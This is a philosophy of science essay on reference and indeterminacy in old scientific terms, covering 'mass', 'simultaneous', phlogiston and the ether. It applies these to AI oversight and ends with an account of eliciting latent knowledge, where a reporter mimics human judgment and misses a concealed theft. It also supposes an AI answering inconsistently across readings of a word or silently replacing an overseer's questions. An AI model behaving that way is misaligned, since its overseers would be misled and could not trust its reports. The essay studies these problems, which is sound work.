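Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and Incommensurability*, reconstructs Field's argument that Newton's word "mass" did not determinately refer to either relativistic mass or proper mass. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that mass does not depend on velocity, which is true only of proper mass. Whichever quantity we choose, Newton was wrong about something important, and Field finds no basis for choosing one error over the other.

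We can also rule out that Newton's word "mass" stood for nothing. Suppose he had weighed an object accurately on a pan balance and reported that its mass was between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms. We want to count that report as true, and it is true of both relativistic mass and rest mass, because the two are equal for a body at rest.

According to Field, each of Newton's uses of "mass" partially denoted both quantities. The word was therefore not ambiguous in the way that "Boris" is for someone who knows two people of that name, where each use stands for just one of them.

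To decide whether a sentence with such a word is true, we assign the word one of its candidates, evaluate the sentence in the ordinary way, and repeat this for every other permitted assignment. On Field's semantics, the sentence is true if it is true under every assignment, false if it is false under every assignment, and otherwise neither.

A body with a proper mass of 3 kilograms moving at 0.8 times the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 5 kilograms, because the square root in the formula is 0.6 and 3 / 0.6 = 5. Its momentum is 5 × 0.8 = 4, in units of kilograms times the speed of light.

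| Newton's belief | If "mass" is relativistic mass | If "mass" is proper mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | True: 5 × 0.8 = 4 | False: 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | Indeterminate |
| Mass does not depend on velocity | False: 3 kg at rest, 5 kg at this speed | True: 3 kg at either speed | Indeterminate |
| Both of these together | False | False | Determinately false |

So Newton's two beliefs could not both have been true, although neither was determinately false by itself. But two indeterminate sentences can also combine into an indeterminate one. "Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass grows with velocity" is true of relativistic mass and false of proper mass. Therefore, if an AI system labeled each sentence of a long answer as true, false or indeterminate, an overseer could not tell from those labels alone whether the whole answer is true on any reading.

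### Choosing candidates together

The conjunction of Newton's two beliefs is false only because we assign "mass" the same candidate in both. If we could read it as relativistic mass in the first and proper mass in the second, the conjunction would be true, and Newton would wrongly appear to agree with Einstein.

The same restriction applies across different words. "Heavier" and "lighter" each have two candidates, but anyone who reads "heavier" by mass has to read "lighter" by mass too. Otherwise, on one reading, the 30-kilogram object on the Moon would be both heavier and lighter than the 10-kilogram object on Earth.

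Field takes a purer example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A community of English speakers loses contact with everyone else before anyone has developed the theory of complex numbers, and then develops it independently. They use the symbols s and b for the two square roots of −1, which we call i and −i. Swapping i and −i throughout any sentence of mathematics leaves its truth value unchanged, so no fact about how these people do mathematics could favour translating s as i over translating it as −i. Field thinks it would be a mistake to suppose that one translation is correct but we can never know which.

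But these people know that s and b are different numbers. If we chose a candidate for each symbol separately, there would be four assignments, and s and b would stand for the same number in two of them. The sentence "s × b = 1" would then be indeterminate, since i × (−i) is 1 but i × i is −1. If we choose the candidates together, only two assignments remain, and the sentence is true under both. The sentence "s = i" is still indeterminate, as it should be.

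An AI system that treats each question separately could break this rule without giving any answer that is false on every reading. Suppose an overseer who has not heard of the distinction asks whether the object on the Moon is heavier than the one on Earth, and the system answers "yes", going by mass. Later the overseer asks whether the object on Earth is heavier than the one on the Moon, and the system again answers "yes", this time going by weight. Each answer is true on some reading of "heavier", but no single reading makes both true.

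### Supervaluation and the list of candidates

Field's rule has the same form as supervaluation, a method philosophers often use for vague words. "Rich" has no sharp boundary, but we could draw one in many acceptable places. Under supervaluation, it is determinately true that Joe is rich if he counts as rich under every acceptable boundary.

One attraction of the method is that it preserves classical logic. "Either the object on the Moon is heavier or it is not" is true whether "heavier" compares mass or weight, so it is determinately true, even though neither half is determinately true on its own. An overseer can therefore be right to insist that the answer must be "yes" or "no" even when there is no determinate fact about which it is.

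The philosopher Timothy Williamson has used the same law of logic to argue that there must be such a fact. Either Joe is rich or he is not, and whichever is true is a fact, even if nobody could ever find it out. Field assumes that anyone who accepts this argument must also say that "heavier" secretly stood for either mass or weight all along. He finds that unbelievable, and denies that we can always infer "it is a determinate fact that Joe is rich" from "Joe is rich".

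A harder problem for supervaluation is to explain which interpretations of a word are admissible. Field considers counting an interpretation as admissible if it is correct or if there is no determinate fact about whether it is correct. But this definition relies on determinacy, which supervaluation was supposed to explain. Field doubts that anyone can avoid this circularity, but thinks we can do without a definition of "determinate", just as we understand "not" without being able to define it in simpler terms.

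The method turns a list of candidates into verdicts but does not supply the list, and a longer list can change a verdict. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, notes that Einstein's 1905 paper defined two masses for a moving body, "longitudinal" and "transverse". In modern terms, the longitudinal mass is the force on a body divided by its acceleration when the force acts along its direction of travel. For our 3-kilogram body at 0.8 of the speed of light, it is 3 × (5/3)³, or about 13.9 kilograms. The sentence "The force that is speeding up this body equals its mass times its acceleration" is false if the mass is 3 kilograms and false if it is 5, so it is determinately false on Field's list. If we add longitudinal mass to the list, the sentence becomes indeterminate.

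One objection to adding longitudinal mass to the list is that it depends on the direction of the push, which Newton would never have accepted. But he would not have accepted a mass that depends on speed either, and relativistic mass is on the list. I know of no clean rule that includes relativistic mass but excludes longitudinal mass, though hardly anyone today would argue for longitudinal mass.

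*Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy* offers an alternative that stays closer to ordinary semantics.

That paper takes the device Lewis used to define theoretical terms and applies it to the theory of truth. We suppose that some interpretation fits the way people use their words, and call a sentence true if it is true on that interpretation, without claiming to know which one it is. Truth then behaves classically, so if "yes or no" is true, one of the two answers is true. But an overseer would gain little from this in practice, because to know whether to rely on a "yes", they would still have to find out whether the interpretations that fit agree about it.

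### "Simultaneous" and its endless candidates

"Heavier" had two candidates. "Simultaneous" has endlessly many, one for each state of motion, as in the question about the flares. Suppose two events are a distance d apart and happen at the same time for an observer on the ground. The philosopher Michael Friedman uses a formula for how far apart in time they are for a second observer, who moves at speed v along the line between them. In ordinary units it is:

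Δt = (v/c) × (d/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

If the events are 300 kilometres apart, d/c, the time light takes to travel between them, is 0.001 seconds. For an observer moving at 30 kilometres per second, v/c is 0.0001 and the square root is almost exactly 1, so the two observers disagree by a tenth of a millionth of a second. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8 and the disagreement is 0.6 × 0.001 / 0.8, or 0.00075 seconds.

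If every state of motion supplies a candidate, Field's rule has the awkward result that "yes" is never determinately true when we ask whether events in different places were simultaneous. Even if clocks on the ground showed exactly the same time for both, nobody would ever have been right to say that the bells of two towns rang together. If the second event here happens more than a thousandth of a second after the first for the observer on the ground, light could have travelled from one to the other. All observers then agree that the first event came first, and "Were they simultaneous?" has the determinate answer "no". If the gap is shorter than that, some observers count the events as simultaneous and others do not, so the question is indeterminate.

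We can soften this by allowing for some imprecision, since people who talk about bells don't care about a thousandth of a second. But the disagreement grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light. At 99.99 per cent of that speed, it is already about seven hundredths of a second for events 300 kilometres apart. So someone has to decide which observers matter, as well as how much precision matters.

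Friedman himself thinks the context usually decides what such a word refers to. Kuhn claimed that these words changed too much for us to compare old statements with new ones. Friedman answers, like Scheffler, that only a change of reference would matter. To find the referent, he looks among the things our best current theory recognises for one that makes a plausible share of the Newtonians' sentences true, explains the phenomena they were explaining, and is what their instruments measured.

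By these tests, when Newtonians said "simultaneous in this frame of reference", they referred to simultaneity in that frame, just as we do. When a physicist didn't mention a frame but was talking about events in a laboratory, "simultaneous" referred to simultaneity in the laboratory's frame. When nothing in the context picked out a frame, Friedman thinks the word had no referent. "Simultaneous" is therefore like "here", which refers to different places depending on where the speaker stands. This was already true in Newton's day, although nobody knew it, because the world was relativistic then too.

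Friedman can then sort the old beliefs one by one. A Newtonian's claim that two events were simultaneous in a certain frame could be true. The general claim that events simultaneous in one frame are simultaneous in every other was false. But it was approximately true for events close together and frames moving slowly relative to each other, and the formula gives the size of the error.

This seems right for the bells, where everyone is standing on the earth. It works less well when there is no obvious frame. Suppose one spacecraft sends a radio signal to another, and someone asks, with no frame in mind, whether the sending and the arrival were simultaneous. All observers agree that they were not. But by Friedman's last rule, the word has no referent here, so "no" would not be true. Field's rule gives the better answer. We can combine the two ideas by using context to rule out as many candidates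 as possible, then checking whether the answer is the same for all that remain.

Some philosophers have argued that naming a frame would still leave the question open. Suppose we send a flash of light to a mirror 300 kilometres away, and it returns after two thousandths of a second. We naturally say it reached the mirror halfway through that time, which assumes that light travels equally fast in both directions. To check that, we would need already synchronised clocks at both ends. If the flash left at t₁ and returned at t₂, it reached the mirror at time t₁ + ε(t₂ − t₁). Conventionalists such as Hans Reichenbach held that any value of ε between 0 and 1 is as correct as one half.

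If they were right, even "simultaneous in this frame" would have endless candidates. Friedman replies that choosing another value only describes the same space-time in skewed coordinates. Newton's space-time can be described that way too, so the possibility of such descriptions shows nothing special about simultaneity in relativity.

Whether the word splits at all can depend on more than a theory's predictions. Field recalls that Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no one could ever verify which distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense. Lorentz thought there was a fact about it anyway, and Einstein thought there was not. Asked about the flares, an AI system with Lorentz's picture of the world would honestly answer "nobody can know", while one with Einstein's picture would answer "that depends on the observer". An overseer could not tell which picture was correct by checking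 the system's forecasts.

### Did Newton mean proper mass all along?

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977). As Ryan reports, they argued that Newton's "mass" referred to proper mass. They also argued that the word refers only to proper mass in modern physics, so it isn't ambiguous there. They did not reject partial denotation as such, so even if they were right about "mass", "heavier than" could still be an example of it.

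Physicists increasingly say "mass" when they mean proper mass. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, describes a decline in the use of relativistic mass over the preceding fifteen years and attributes it to a series of journal articles and to standard practice in particle physics. Einstein wrote in a letter that it is not proper to speak of the relativistic mass M as the mass of a moving body, although Petkov objects that an English translation made the letter sound stricter than the German.

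But this is weak evidence about Newton. According to Brown, the debate was about which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners. Those are good reasons to choose a definition, but they don't show what the word stood for in 1687. They would matter if Jackman is right that later usage helps settle what earlier speakers meant. In that case, late twentieth-century textbook writers helped make it true that Newton had been talking about proper mass.

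A better argument for Earman and Fine might be that Newton was almost right if he meant proper mass. At the earth's speed around the sun, proper mass times velocity falls short of the true momentum by about five parts in a billion, which nobody in Newton's time could have noticed. But he was also almost right if he meant relativistic mass. His belief that mass stays constant would then be wrong by the same five parts in a billion for a body that speeds up from rest to that speed. The errors are equal because they come from the same factor, so we cannot use their size to determine which quantity Newton meant.

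This also weakens Norton's account of "mass". He takes the word to refer, in both theories, to the property that measures a body's resistance to acceleration. At low speeds, Newtonian and relativistic physicists assign the same mass to the moon and use it in the same laws, up to tiny errors, and Norton thinks this is enough for them to be talking about the same thing. The agreement does show that Newton was talking about something real. But the moon's proper mass and its relativistic mass both fit Norton's description, and they differ far too little at low speeds for the agreement to settle which one the word refers to. Even if referents are sparse, as Norton believes realists should hold, "mass" still seems to have two very similar candidates.

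Papineau raised a different objection, which Ryan endorses. Field believes that many current scientific terms are also indeterminate. "Proper mass" and "relativistic mass" may therefore split too, and some of the new candidates might make an old sentence true while others make it false. We would then have no clear reason to expect any of Newton's sentences to be determinately true. Ryan concludes that Field cannot consistently hold both that some of these sentences are determinately true and that our present terms are indeterminate. He makes the same objection to Devitt, who uses partial reference to explain how successive theories can be about the same things.

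The two claims are compatible, however. A new split makes a sentence indeterminate only if the new candidates disagree about that sentence. Suppose the object on Newton's balance measured 1.215 kilograms, and physicists later divide mass into ten quantities that differ by at most one part in a thousand for objects on a balance. "Between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms" would be true of all ten, since that range leaves a margin of about four parts in a thousand on each side. Papineau's objection does establish that nobody can check a sentence against candidates nobody has thought of. An answer with a wide margin is more likely to remain determinate after the next split than one with a narrow margin, and we have much less reason to expect this of claims without any margin, such as exact laws.

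### Can our own words be indeterminate?

We have the distinction that earlier speakers lacked, so we can see that "heavier" was indeterminate. Field thinks the words we use now could be in the same position. Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate, Einstein discovered the same about "more massive than", and future physicists may find distinctions that we miss.

Stephen Leeds denies this in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (1997). Field traces the denial to a disquotational view of reference. On this view, the reference of our own words is fully given by sentences such as "'Mass' refers to mass and to nothing else", which we accept automatically. We can ask what someone else's word refers to only by translating it into our language. Sometimes no single translation is best, as with the old word "heavier", and then we may call the word indeterminate. But we do not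 translate our own words, so the question of their indeterminacy never arises.

Field replies that physicists already have reason to suspect some of their own terms. They generally expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace some of the quantities in Einstein's theory, such as the Ricci tensor, which describes one aspect of the curvature of space-time. These quantities seem to make no physical sense at very small scales, but physicists still use them because they do not know what will replace them. "The Ricci tensor" probably neither refers in a straightforward way nor fails to refer altogether. If it makes sense to suspect indeterminacy here, Field sees no reason to rule it out for terms whose faults we have not yet discovered.

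The two square roots of −1 also pose a difficulty for Leeds. If the isolated community's symbol s is indeterminate, it would be chauvinistic to think our own i is determinate, since nothing we do singles out one of the roots either. If we added s to our own language, there would be no fact about whether s = i.

Field explains how "'i' refers to i and to nothing else" can be true even though "i" is indeterminate. He argues that "refers" is indeterminate too, and that we have to interpret the two terms together. If we assign one root to "i", then "refers" has to connect the symbol with that root, and if we assign the other, "refers" changes to match. The sentence is true either way, so "i" seems to have a definite referent although it does not.

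Field admits that this alone would not convince Leeds, who would ask what it means to say that i was indeterminate. Field's answer depends on how someone who regards a sentence as indeterminate distributes their confidence between it and its negation, and does not rely on a theory of reference.

Leeds replies that when we call a vague word like "rich" indeterminate, we set it aside from the part of our language that we treat as first class, and find that it has no uniquely best translation into that part. Field doubts that this works, because a determinate word might also lack an exact translation there. Even if it does work, he thinks, it would allow i to be indeterminate after all. We could treat as first class only the statement that −1 has two square roots, without a name for either, and then i would have no best translation.

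Leeds's view would offer people who question AI systems less reassurance than it might seem to. Leeds grants that words from an earlier theory can be indeterminate when someone with a later theory translates them. If an AI system draws distinctions that its overseer does not, the overseer's words can be indeterminate in the same way when the system translates them. The overseer could correctly say, on Leeds's view, that "heavier" refers to being heavier and to nothing else. The system would still have two ways to translate the question about the object on the Moon, with opposite answers. Once the overseer learned the difference between mass and weight, they would need to translate their old word too.

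## Abandoned terms and questions with false presuppositions

The old word "heavier" had two candidate referents, so we can answer a question that uses it by checking whether both give the same answer. Most philosophers think that "phlogiston" had no referent. Yet chemists used the word for much of the eighteenth century to predict what would burn, and some of their claims about phlogiston still sound true.

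### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl took the word "phlogiston" from the Greek for "combustible" (Kusch 2015, *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*). On Stahl's theory, anything that can burn contains phlogiston and gives it off in burning. A metal also loses phlogiston when it rusts or when roasting turns it to powder, and what remains is a "calx", which we would call an oxide. Charcoal is rich in phlogiston, so heating a calx with charcoal puts the phlogiston back and restores the metal. On Joseph Priestley's account, which used the theory, things stop burning in a closed jar because the air has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold.

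In 1774 Priestley focused sunlight on the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that was, in a phrase Hao quotes, "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. The Science History Institute's *Joseph Priestley* explains that he named the gas, which we call oxygen, "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it could absorb the most phlogiston from a burning substance. His number was about right, since air is about 21 per cent oxygen and a jar of pure oxygen holds nearly five times as much of it as a jar of air.

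The theory had trouble explaining why metals get heavier as they turn into calxes. A few chemists suggested that phlogiston has negative weight. Others more sensibly accepted that a burning body absorbs something from the air, but held that it also gives off phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier came to think that absorption alone explained the whole process. As Priestley described the difference, metals are compounds of phlogiston and a calx in the old theory and simple substances in the new one.

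Priestley seemed to have a decisive reply in 1783. He heated the calx of lead in "inflammable air" (hydrogen), which he took to be phlogiston, and the gas disappeared, apparently into the metal. But Henry Cavendish had found that inflammable air and dephlogisticated air (oxygen) produce water when a spark ignites them. Lavoisier could therefore say that the calx had released oxygen, which had combined with the hydrogen to form water. In 1785 he passed steam over hot iron in a gun barrel and announced that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen. The modern figure is about 0.888.

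Richard Kirwan, who had perhaps the most developed version of the phlogiston theory, held that inflammable air was phlogiston and that it could combine with dephlogisticated air to make "fixed air" (carbon dioxide). He abandoned the theory in 1791, mainly because he knew of no clear experiment that showed the two combining in this way.

### One question under each theory of reference

Suppose someone in 1775 asks, "Does dephlogisticated air support combustion better than common air?" One reason to answer "yes" is that Priestley had a jar of the gas and could demonstrate the effect.

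If reference depends on description, this is hard to justify. Nothing fits the description "air from which someone has removed the phlogiston", because phlogiston never existed. "Dephlogisticated air" then names nothing, and neither "yes" nor "no" is true. The description "air that contains no phlogiston" works even less well, because every gas fits it. Common air would then be one kind of dephlogisticated air, and the answer would be "no", because common air does not support combustion better than itself.

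If reference depends on causal contact, the phrase named whatever was in Priestley's jar, and the answer is "yes". But the same theory also gives "phlogiston" a referent. Nola (1980), in *Fixing the Reference of Theoretical Terms*, raised this objection against Kripke and Putnam, and Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, raised it against Devitt, who held that a theoretical term refers to the aspects of reality that prompted its use. Oxygen prompted chemists to talk about phlogiston, so "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen. Devitt suggested in conversation that the aspect must be "appropriate", but Cummiskey replied that this tells us little until someone explains what makes an aspect appropriate.

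This mistake also affects the answer to our question. If "phlogiston" meant oxygen, then "dephlogisticated air", read word by word, meant air without its oxygen, which puts out a candle. A causal theorist can therefore answer "yes" by taking the whole phrase to refer to the gas in the jar, or "no" by reading it word by word. When Kirwan pointed to a jar of inflammable air and called it phlogiston, he was presumably naming hydrogen.

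Psillos's hybrid account does better with "phlogiston". It requires a referent to cause the phenomena in the way the theory describes. In the theory, phlogiston leaves a burning body, but oxygen actually combines with it, so "phlogiston" did not refer to oxygen. However, chemists also explained the behaviour of dephlogisticated air by its power to absorb phlogiston. If that explanation is part of the core description, "dephlogisticated air" doesn't refer either. Hao avoids this problem by tying the description to Priestley's experiment, since chemists can still isolate oxygen by his method. This seems the best defence of "yes", because it relies on something Priestley got right.

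### Kitcher's reference potential

Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that "dephlogisticated air" could refer to different things on different occasions. A community may have several ways of fixing what a word refers to, some by contact with a sample and others by description. Kitcher called the collection of these ways the word's reference potential. The speaker's main intention on a given occasion determines which one applies. Kitcher (1982) developed this view of conceptual change in more detail.

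Kitcher proposes that different utterances of the same term can differ in reference, whereas partial denotation divides the reference of a single utterance. When Priestley reported that his chest felt light and easy after breathing the new gas, which he called dephlogisticated air, he mainly intended to talk about the gas itself, so he referred to oxygen and his report could be true. When he described dephlogisticated air as what remains once the phlogiston has gone, he intended to talk about whatever fits that description, and he referred to nothing because nothing fits it.

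So the truth conditions of the 1775 question depend on what the asker means. If the asker is pointing at the jar, the answer is "yes". If the asker is working through Stahl's theory and wants to know what happens to air as it loses phlogiston, there may be no true direct answer. Both askers would use the same words, and neither would notice that their questions differed.

Psillos rejected this way of dividing up a word's uses. On his account, a term's reference depends on its core description, and Priestley would have described the gas in the same way whether he was breathing it or theorising about it. Priestley could have argued, "The gas in this jar is dephlogisticated air. Dephlogisticated air readily absorbs phlogiston. So the gas in this jar readily absorbs phlogiston." If "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen in the first sentence and to whatever fits the theory in the second, its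 reference changes partway through and the argument is invalid. It is more natural to say that his reasoning was valid and his second premise was wrong.

Critics also suspect that Kitcher's account depends on charitable interpretation. He relied on a principle of humanity, which tells interpreters to assume that a speaker's beliefs, aims and surroundings are related much as their own are. An interpreter who knows about oxygen can easily decide that Priestley meant oxygen whenever this makes him sensible, so Priestley's success in referring depends partly on what we think. We could appeal to his physical contact with the gas instead, but the substance in the jar was at once oxygen, a gas and a supporter of combustion, so the qua problem returns. Or we could ask what Priestley would have said if he had learned the truth. He did hear Lavoisier's case over many years, and he never gave up phlogiston.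 It isn't obvious that there is a fact about what he would have said, or that it would settle what he referred to in 1775.

These objections are strong if we want to know what Priestley was referring to, but they matter less to someone who has to reply to him. A person answering a question has good reason to consider what would make it sensible to ask, and can do this without claiming to know what every word refers to.

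### Schurz's correspondence theorem

Gerhard Schurz looks for whatever plays the old expression's role in the new theory. His *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence* sets out a theorem that guarantees such a counterpart exists if four conditions hold.

1. The old and new theories share a vocabulary for describing tests and their results, and there are at least two different kinds of test.
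2. The old theory contains a theoretical expression φ that each kind of test measures. In symbols, Aᵢ → (φ ↔ Rᵢ): under test conditions Aᵢ, a thing is φ exactly when it shows result Rᵢ.
3. The new theory yields the same predictions from one kind of test to another, and it does so by way of a theoretical description of its own.
4. Neither theory allows anyone to infer, from what a thing is, which tests it will undergo. The nature of a metal doesn't tell us whether somebody will drop it in acid.

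A metal roasted in air is "rich in phlogiston" exactly when it turns into a calx, and a metal put in acid is rich in phlogiston exactly when it forms a salt. Together, these claims imply that a metal that turned into a calx in air will form a salt in acid. This prediction is valuable because nobody could have learned it just by watching metals in air.

The theorem states that the new theory then contains an expression φ* for which

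A → (φ ↔ φ*)

Within the range of tests A, something is φ if and only if it is φ*. The theories can contradict each other on everything else, because the proof uses only the part of the old theory that connects φ with the tests.

For Schurz, being rich in phlogiston corresponds to being electropositive, which roughly means tending to give up electrons. Losing phlogiston corresponds to giving electrons to a bonding partner. "Phlogiston" itself corresponds to nothing, because the tests did not identify the supposed substance. The old chemists were right about how the loss of phlogiston was connected with what they observed, but wrong about what happened inside the metal. If one of them had asked "Does zinc lose phlogiston when it turns into a calx?", we could call the answer "yes" indirectly true, since zinc atoms give electrons to oxygen. We could not say the same of an answer about what phlogiston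 weighs.

The theorem applies only to theories that face more than one kind of test, so it doesn't cover a theory that posits a separate cause for each phenomenon. Schurz gives the example of Aristotle's physics, which had a distinct cause for each kind of motion. The predictions also have to be right, and the one about metals has exceptions. Copper turns black when heated in air but hardly reacts with hydrochloric acid, so the correspondence holds only for a narrower set of cases or as a matter of degree.

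The theorem also does not guarantee a single counterpart outside the range of the tests. In *Structural Correspondence, Indirect Reference, and Partial Truth*, Schurz (2009) applies the theorem to phlogiston and to Newton's "mass", whose two counterparts differ at high speeds.

Schurz treats the correspondence as a discovery about the world and does not claim that Priestley meant electrons. The discovery lets us assign new referents to the old expressions without making the successful predictions false. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, similarly argues that phlogiston theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure, and that we can regard some of its central terms as referring.

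### Could chemists have kept the word?

The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang thinks they could have. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, he argues that chemists went over to Lavoisier more slowly and less unanimously than most accounts suggest, and that Lavoisier's theory had serious faults of its own. Lavoisier believed that oxygen makes acids acidic, which is why its name means "acid-former". He expected chemists to extract it one day from muriatic acid, which is hydrogen chloride and contains no oxygen. He also thought that the heat of a fire comes from caloric released by oxygen gas as it condenses, but gunpowder burns without any oxygen gas around it.

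Chemists kept the word "oxygen" after dropping their false beliefs about acids and caloric, much as physicists kept "electricity" after giving up the electric fluid. Nobody concludes from those errors that oxygen does not exist. In 1784 Cavendish wrote that experiments could hardly decide between the phlogiston and oxygen theories because, in his view, adding dephlogisticated air to a body comes to the same thing as removing its phlogiston and adding water.

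Chang concludes that chemists should have gone on developing both theories. Kusch objects that there was no single phlogiston system to develop, since its supporters disagreed even about what water and fixed air are. He also objects that Chang neglects the reasons converts gave for switching. Kusch is probably right that most chemists had good grounds to follow Lavoisier. But having good grounds to prefer a new theory doesn't by itself justify saying that an old word names nothing.

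If chemists had kept the word "phlogiston", they would have had to decide what it named. The chemist William Odling suggested in 1871 that the phlogistonists had been talking about what we now call chemical energy. Schurz's correspondence suggests electrons instead. The two proposals can give opposite answers to the question "Which contains more phlogiston?" Burning a kilogram of magnesium releases about 25 megajoules of heat, while burning a kilogram of sulphur to sulphur dioxide releases about 9, so the answer is magnesium if phlogiston is energy. But the sulphur gives up about 50% more electrons than the magnesium, as chemists usually count them, so the answer is sulphur if phlogiston is electrons. The word would have become a split term. It became an abandoned term instead partly because chemists decided to drop it.

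### The ether

Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light was a wave in the luminiferous ether, a medium that filled all of space. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory predicted how much light a surface reflects. For light that strikes glass head-on, the fraction is ((n − 1)/(n + 1))², where n measures how much the glass slows light down. Ordinary glass has an n of about 1.5, so a single surface reflects about 4 per cent.

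James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory gives the same result. Schurz matches the speed at which Fresnel's ether particles vibrate with the strength of Maxwell's oscillating field. So if someone in 1830 had asked how much of the ether's vibration a glass surface reflects, we could still answer "about 4 per cent" without misleading them about the glass.

The question "How fast is the earth moving through the ether?" falsely presupposes that there is an ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along paths at right angles, and looked for a shift in the pattern of bright and dark bands that formed where the halves met again. If the earth moved through the ether at the speed of its orbit, the pattern should have shifted by about 0.4 of a band's width. They found less than a twentieth of that shift.

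One could report this result by answering that the earth hardly moves through the ether at all, and some physicists did suppose that the earth drags the nearby ether along with it. In 1905 Einstein showed that physics could do without the ether, and most physicists eventually stopped believing in it. The earlier answer had made the result look like a surprising fact about the ether's speed.

Rivat lists "luminiferous ether" with "phlogiston" among the terms that seem to have referred to nothing real. Psillos held that "luminiferous ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. But even if Psillos was right, the question about the earth's speed has no answer, since under relativity we cannot measure that speed against the field as a whole.

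### Presuppositions and corrective answers

Nuel Belnap worked out the logic of questions with false presuppositions, and Van Fraassen (1980) gives a short version in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. A direct answer gives just enough information to answer the question completely. A presupposition of a question is anything that all its direct answers imply, and a corrective answer denies a presupposition.

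Van Fraassen's example is "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or did you wear the white one?" Both direct answers imply that you wore one of the two hats, so the question presupposes that you did. "Neither" is a corrective answer because it denies this presupposition. Most theorists do not count corrective answers as direct answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions.

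"I did not wear the white one" doesn't imply a direct answer by itself. But someone who assumes that you wore one of the two hats will conclude that you wore the black one. Van Fraassen calls such a reply complete relative to the presupposition. More generally, a reply is complete relative to a theory if the reply and the theory together imply a direct answer. So what people conclude from a reply depends on what they already believe, and a true reply can lead them to a false conclusion if those beliefs are false.

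### Three replies to a question about coal

Suppose a chemist in 1780 asks, "How much phlogiston does this coal contain?"

If someone asks how much phlogiston a piece of coal contains, we could reply "none", but it is not clear whether that is true. On what Stalnaker (1973) describes as the standard account of presupposition, a sentence has a truth value only if what it presupposes is true. If "This coal contains no phlogiston" presupposes that phlogiston exists, it is neither true nor false. If it only denies that the coal contains phlogiston, it is true, and the question has a true direct answer. Van Fraassen defines a question's presuppositions as what all its direct answers imply, so in that case the question would not presuppose that phlogiston exists.

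Stalnaker prefers to explain presupposition partly by what speakers believe, intend and expect. This approach better explains what is wrong with "none". The chemist takes it for granted that phlogiston exists and that things burn by losing it, and "none" leaves both assumptions in place. Given the chemist's theory, it also answers "no" to the question "Will this coal burn?" So "none" could be true and still persuade the chemist that the coal is useless as fuel. An overseer who graded an AI system's answers only for truth might accept it.

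The corrective answer "There is no such thing" removes the mistaken assumption and is easier to follow than "It contains none, because there is no phlogiston". In *How to Deny a Presupposition*, Cohen discusses a similar sentence, "The King of France is not bald, because there is no King of France", and observes that people who want to deny a presupposition usually put it another way.

But the correction leaves out much that the chemist had right. The coal will burn, and it will turn a calx back into metal, as the theory predicted. Someone told only that phlogiston does not exist may not know which of these beliefs to keep. The correction can also dismiss a question that has an answer. If Kirwan asked it and meant inflammable air, a reasonable reply might be "about 5 per cent by weight", which is roughly how much hydrogen ordinary coal contains.

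Or we could answer the question we think the chemist needs answered, and say, "A kilogram of it gives about 30 megajoules of heat." That helps someone who wants to heat a room, but a metalworker might care more about how much metal the coal can recover. A kilogram of pure carbon can recover about 34 kilograms of lead from lead calx. Someone else may want to know how much ash the coal will leave. The chemist's theory ties all three to phlogiston, so we have to guess which one matters, and the chemist may never find out that we guessed.

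A chemist who is given only the figure for heat can also go on believing in phlogiston. The chemist may take 30 megajoules to be a measure of the phlogiston stored in the coal, but the heat comes from the coal reacting with oxygen, and the coal would not burn in a jar of nitrogen. It would be better to say that phlogiston does not exist and then give the heat as the answer to a different question. If an AI system silently replaced its overseer's questions with better ones, its answers could be accurate and useful for years while the overseer went on believing in something that does not exist.

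## Translating an AI's world model into human terms

A historian can answer a question about phlogiston because they have learned both the old chemistry and the new. Nobody has learned the unfamiliar categories an AI system might use to predict the world, so people would have to train a translator, and they could teach it only with questions whose answers they already know. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it has learned about the world, including information no human can check.

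### The predictor and the reporter

In Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment about a diamond in a vault, the AI chooses its actions using a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them.

A plan can make the diamond look safe on camera even though it will be stolen. If a plan would let a thief take the diamond and put up a screen with a picture of it, the predicted video will show a diamond. The predictor has to take the screen into account to get that video right, so in some sense it represents the fact that the diamond will be gone, but people watching the video can't tell. They could install more cameras, but the system might then find a plan that makes the diamond look safe on those too.

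Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on simple cases, where any tampering is obvious and they are sure of the answer. They hope it will keep answering correctly when they are not sure.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms and uses them to answer the question. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. In the simple cases people are right, so both give the same answers. When the thief puts up the screen, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the trainers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets the better score.

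Christiano and colleagues try several ways to favour the direct translator and find a possible failure in each. One is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the translator could end up more complex than the simulator. A penalty for computing time looks better, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They leave open whether a clever set of training questions could make this penalty work.

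Another idea is to let people adopt the best predictive model a machine can find, so that they can label harder cases themselves. In the worst case, that model has no entry for "diamond" or "robber", so people could use it to forecast the video perfectly and still not know how to answer the question.

### The correspondence c

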